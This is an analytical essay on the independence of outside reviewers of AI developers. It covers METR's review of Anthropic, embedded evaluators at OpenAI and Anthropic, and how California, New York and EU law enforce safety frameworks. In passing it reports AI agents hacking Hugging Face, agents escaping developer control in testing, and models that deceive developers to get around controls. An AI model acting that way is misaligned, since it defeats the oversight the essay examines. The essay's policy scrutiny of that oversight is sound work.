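Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's automated tests to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees first chose other answers. Anthropic contacted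 them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use exists only after a release. The review began on 6 March, when the model was already public, and ended on 27 April, so it could correct Anthropic's argument but not influence the decision to release.

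Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. The public can't learn much about a reviewer's independence from a review that the company allowed, because the company might have blocked a more damaging one. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had followed.

Under its current policy, Anthropic gives a formal reviewer the risk report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive has normally approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

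### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer of a written report wouldn't find the secret training run if the company left it out, and testing the finished model wouldn't reveal it either. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unfinished models since GPT-4, but these mostly examine what a model can do, not how the company behaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

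An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea "great" on 12 September. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

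OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organizations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |
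| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

The assessors see much more than the public does. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work covering training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI is giving Apollo unreleased models, training data, records from its monitors and conversations with selected researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can read models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask OpenAI for more, but it can refuse.

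METR would have a good chance of finding the secret run if it was the run METR is studying. Transluce is examining the tests, so it might never come across the run.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees on the facts, calling its access "not comparable" to an employee's. The public could compare the program with the pledge because the assessors were free to publish their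 terms.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. OpenAI's protocols include disclosures and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Goodfire's position is the most awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion. Mowshowitz, who cites that report, thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Goodfire may still make the models safer, but its work is not much of a check on OpenAI.

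### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic's access terms are broader. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. That would give them a better chance of noticing the secret run than assessors with a fixed list of records, though six people can't watch everything.

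Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings. It can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and with the consulting company Accenture, whose independence is more doubtful. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has some interest in keeping them confident in the technology.

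METR published a report on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. NPR says the report raised concern about how close companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI, and some people called for new regulation. Five days after the report, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its AI research threshold. The public therefore had an outside assessment before it had the company's own finding, though this order doesn't show that METR forced the disclosure. OpenAI's assessors had only just begun work by early December, so nobody can yet compare the two arrangements' results.

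### Five questions about independence

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and workspace |
| Who chooses the scope? | METR has broad access, which Anthropic grants | OpenAI approves access; METR sets priorities within one training run |
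| What is withheld? | Sensitive material in categories set in advance, as Anthropic applies them | Confidential information, unconfirmed statements by staff (Apollo) and results on internal-only models (Transluce) |
| Who can publish a disagreement? | METR, without a veto by Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce, which can also say how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Anthropic, by withdrawing access | OpenAI, by not renewing short pilots |

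Anthropic does better than OpenAI on scope and on what it withholds. The two are closer on publication than the criticism of OpenAI might suggest. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's terms say that OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Both arrangements are weak on the last question.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, too close to the company's staff and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's rules for formal reviewers of its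 risk reports exclude relatives, partners and housemates of its staff, but not friends.

The evidence so far suggests that METR doesn't simply approve what Anthropic sends it. METR called the company's evidence inadequate at a time when Anthropic could have blocked publication. But METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and its criticism didn't prevent a release. Nobody knows whether METR would keep its access after a finding that prevented one.

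Evaluators who are both expert and fully independent may also be hard to find. People who know how a model can mislead its testers have often worked with the companies that build such models, and an evaluator with no previous contact with Anthropic would need a long time to understand its systems. Using several evaluators with different funders and backgrounds would help, because they are less likely to share the same blind spots or personal ties.

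### Secrets and security

The companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic says some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Each additional person with access also increases the risk of a leak. Embedded evaluation is meant to reduce this problem by letting a few people see the evidence on site and publish only their conclusions.

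That justifies redacting a jailbreak or a security flaw, but it is a weaker reason for the rule that prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Under that rule, Transluce could not have told the public what it found about the research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident. Its complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, which could act on them, but outsiders would have to trust that it did.

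OpenAI's rules on conversations with staff could have a similar effect. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the paused run never stopped. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, such as computing records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. These rules prevent an assessor from publishing office rumors as findings. But according to NPR, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. After the October dismissals, an engineer with something serious to report might not accept that condition.

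Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks. The access is similar, but Anthropic and OpenAI can send away evaluators whose findings they dislike. Banks don't have that power over their examiners, who answer to a regulator.

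## What changes when the law stands behind a promise

The law gives bank examiners the power to demand records. No law gave anyone a similar power over AI developers when they wrote their first safety frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that concern these frameworks, but the laws differ greatly in what they add to a company's own promises.

A law can require a developer to publish a framework, require it to follow the one it published, set a minimum standard for the framework's content, or let the government stop a release. A law that does one of these doesn't necessarily do the others.

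| Effect | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Full text goes to the regulator; the public may get a summary |
| Duty to follow it | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, for companies that sign the Code |
| Minimum standard for its content | Ten topics, but no required level of safety | The same ten topics, "in detail" | Yes, though partly in general terms |
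| Power to stop a release | No | No | Yes |

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally.

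The statute doesn't set how low the risk must be or what a developer must do when a model crosses a threshold. A company could probably cover the topic of outside assessment by writing in its framework that it uses outside assessors where appropriate. But if it promises to halt development, the law requires it to keep that promise for as long as the promise remains in the framework.

SB 53 is more exact about timing. By the day it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how outsiders were involved in them. The law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use. Under that definition, Google could not have defended a late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. The same section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, also forbids materially false or misleading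 statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

A company can materially change its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty for breaking these rules, including the duty to follow the framework, is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

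The law protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection is strong but covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who came across a secret training run might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. The new protection also doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals.

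Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Most of it covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the model does so outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

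### New York's RAISE Act

New York cannot enforce its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

The amendment brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final law also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

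New York's coverage thresholds and 30-day rule on changes match California's, although New York covers only models developed, deployed or operated in the state. The other differences are small but useful. The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and may consider requiring further disclosures, so New York could become stricter without another statute.

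New York also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. The filing covers ownership and contact details, not the model's safety, so the requirement is not a safety license. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

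### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required companies that put such models on the European market to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The requirement to have a safety framework comes from the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, rather than from the Act itself. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. A signatory that ignored its own framework would therefore weaken its legal defense. In 2025, Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

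Under the Code, a signatory's framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers, or other suitable criteria where tiers don't work, and explain what level of risk it will accept. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

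These rules appear to have influenced OpenAI. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the Frontier Governance Framework it later wrote for regulators includes harmful manipulation and the Code's other three risks.

A signatory must give the EU's AI Office its full framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. The public version can be a summary, and the company has to publish it only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European whistleblower law protects people, including contractors and former employees, who report breaches of the Act to the authorities.

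Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers don't need approval before a release, so the Commission would have to act quickly to prevent one. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Has a regulator acted on a broken framework?

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalized a developer for breaking its own safety framework, though outsiders have made several allegations and California has sued OpenAI on related grounds.

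The Midas Project made the first of these allegations in February, Fortune (2026) reported. It accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that its safety report clarified ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework. The state would not say whether it was investigating, according to Fortune.

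A second set of allegations in September was easier to check. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI is supposed to assign each new model a tier from one to three for each of four risks. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so using it doesn't fully replace the missing ratings.

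The dispute also shows that a company may have two frameworks with different legal standing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its promise to halt development, but the company wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy the law. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that both count. Until a court decides, it is safer not to assume that the law backs every promise a developer publishes.

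California began its own action after the Hugging Face attack, serving OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and suing on 16 November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

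The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An internal policy may also differ from a published framework, and OpenAI could probably have followed its Preparedness Framework and still had the July incident. So the lawsuit is decent evidence that a state will act when a company's conduct contradicts its assurances, but it does not yet test the duty to follow a framework.

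The older laws may prove more useful than SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) reports that SB 53 provides only for a financial penalty, whereas the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the risky activities. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

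California says it has struggled to get information from OpenAI even with legal powers. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state's lawsuit accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court can compel a company to produce more, but a dangerous model may be on the market before the court decides.

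### A framework loosened a month before a release

Suppose a developer has promised that independent outsiders will test every major release for four weeks before it comes out. On 1 March 2027, the developer changes "will" to "may" in that promise, and on 1 April it releases a new model without the tests. Its revenue is $50 billion a year, roughly the annual rate Fortune reported for OpenAI in December 2026. It operates in all three places and has signed the European Code.

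| | What the developer must do | Maximum fine if it doesn't | Time to earn that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish the new text and a justification by 31 March; report by 1 April how far outsiders were involved | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| New York | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | About 10 minutes, then 32 |
| European Union | Send the new text and reasons to the AI Office within five business days; show that the risk is acceptable; use independent evaluators unless an exception applies | 3% of annual revenue, or $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

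In California and New York, the developer could meet every deadline and pay no penalty. The public might get one day's notice that the outside tests had become optional. If the developer released the model three weeks after the change, it could publish the new text and its reasons after the model was already in use. An attorney general might argue that the developer had violated the framework still on its website, but it isn't clear under the statutes which version applies until the new one is published.

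The European rules would make the change much harder, because the Code would still require outside evaluators after the company removed its promise. The company could claim an exception, but if the Commission disagreed, it could demand the tests or restrict the model.

Now suppose the developer leaves the promise in place and breaks it. This violates SB 53, but the fine alone is too small to make keeping the promise worthwhile. The maximum is $1 million per violation, while the developer's monthly revenue is about $4.2 billion. If waiting for the tests would cost even 1% of a month's revenue, or $42 million, the wait would cost 42 times the maximum fine for one violation. California doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might find several. Bad publicity or a separate lawsuit could also cost the company far more than the fine.

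The amendment rule would not have preserved Anthropic's promise to pause either. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy counts as a framework under SB 53, Anthropic published version 3.0 and its reasons on the day the change took effect, well within the 30 days the law allows.

### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to [AI developers] to choose what the rules are". Critics worry that a company will protect itself by choosing rules it can't break. If it promises that its safeguards will block 95% of attacks, an investigator can measure the result and prove a violation, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

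A larger penalty gives a company more reason to keep its promise, but also more reason to word it vaguely. Suppose a precise promise carries a 20% chance of a penalty and a vague one carries a 1% chance (both figures are invented). If the maximum fine is $1 million, vague wording saves the company up to $190,000 on average, which hardly matters to a large developer. If the maximum is $1.5 billion, it saves up to $285 million.

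OpenAI's two disputes fit this concern. In February it could point to ambiguous language. In September outsiders could easily identify a possible breach because the tiers were missing. But the law can't explain all the vague wording, since Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their wording in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid firm promises, and frameworks scored poorly even when nobody could enforce them.

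Minimum standards are the usual proposal for reducing companies' incentive to make vague promises. If every framework must include measurable tiers and outside evaluation, a company can't escape those duties by writing "may". The return of manipulation to OpenAI's list suggests that minimum standards can work for the choice of risks. They work less well for the level of safety, because the European Code still lets companies decide, subject to the regulator's scrutiny, what counts as acceptable, so some incentive to be vague remains.

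Binding rules also require a government to know what to demand. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to be confident about detailed rules. It warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and that waiting could leave society exposed. This is a good argument for leaving technical methods open, but it is much weaker when applied to rules about notice or outside review, which governments can write without knowing which capability will appear next. For instance, requiring a company to announce any loosening of its commitments 60 days in advance would need no new science.

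### Federal measures and proposals

The US federal government's arrangement with AI developers is voluntary, but the government has shown that it can stop a release. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Voluntary access has none of the four legal effects. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, calls the resulting system licensing in practice.

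This lets the government stop a release without a published standard for doing so. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. A developer can't easily plan for a rule it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether a decision to block a model was about safety.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has none of the four legal effects either, because it is only a pledge.

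Three major proposals were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic and its chief executive have also made their own proposals.

| Proposal | Main effects |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Power to stop a release, but no binding federal safety standards |
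| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Power to stop a release, because advanced models would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Power to stop a release; government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Anthropic's proposed framework | Duty to publish; minimum standards for testing, security and outside review; power to block a release |
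| Amodei's five principles | Required risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which would set minimum standards; limits on the pace of development |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and proposes penalties based on global revenue that rise with repeated violations. That would fix the main weakness of the state fines. At the European rate of 3%, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

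In his November essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei goes further and proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human researchers. Blocking releases would not be enough, because a company could use a dangerous model internally to build the next one without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If capabilities doubled every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated for cyber tasks in February, they would grow about fourteenfold in that time.
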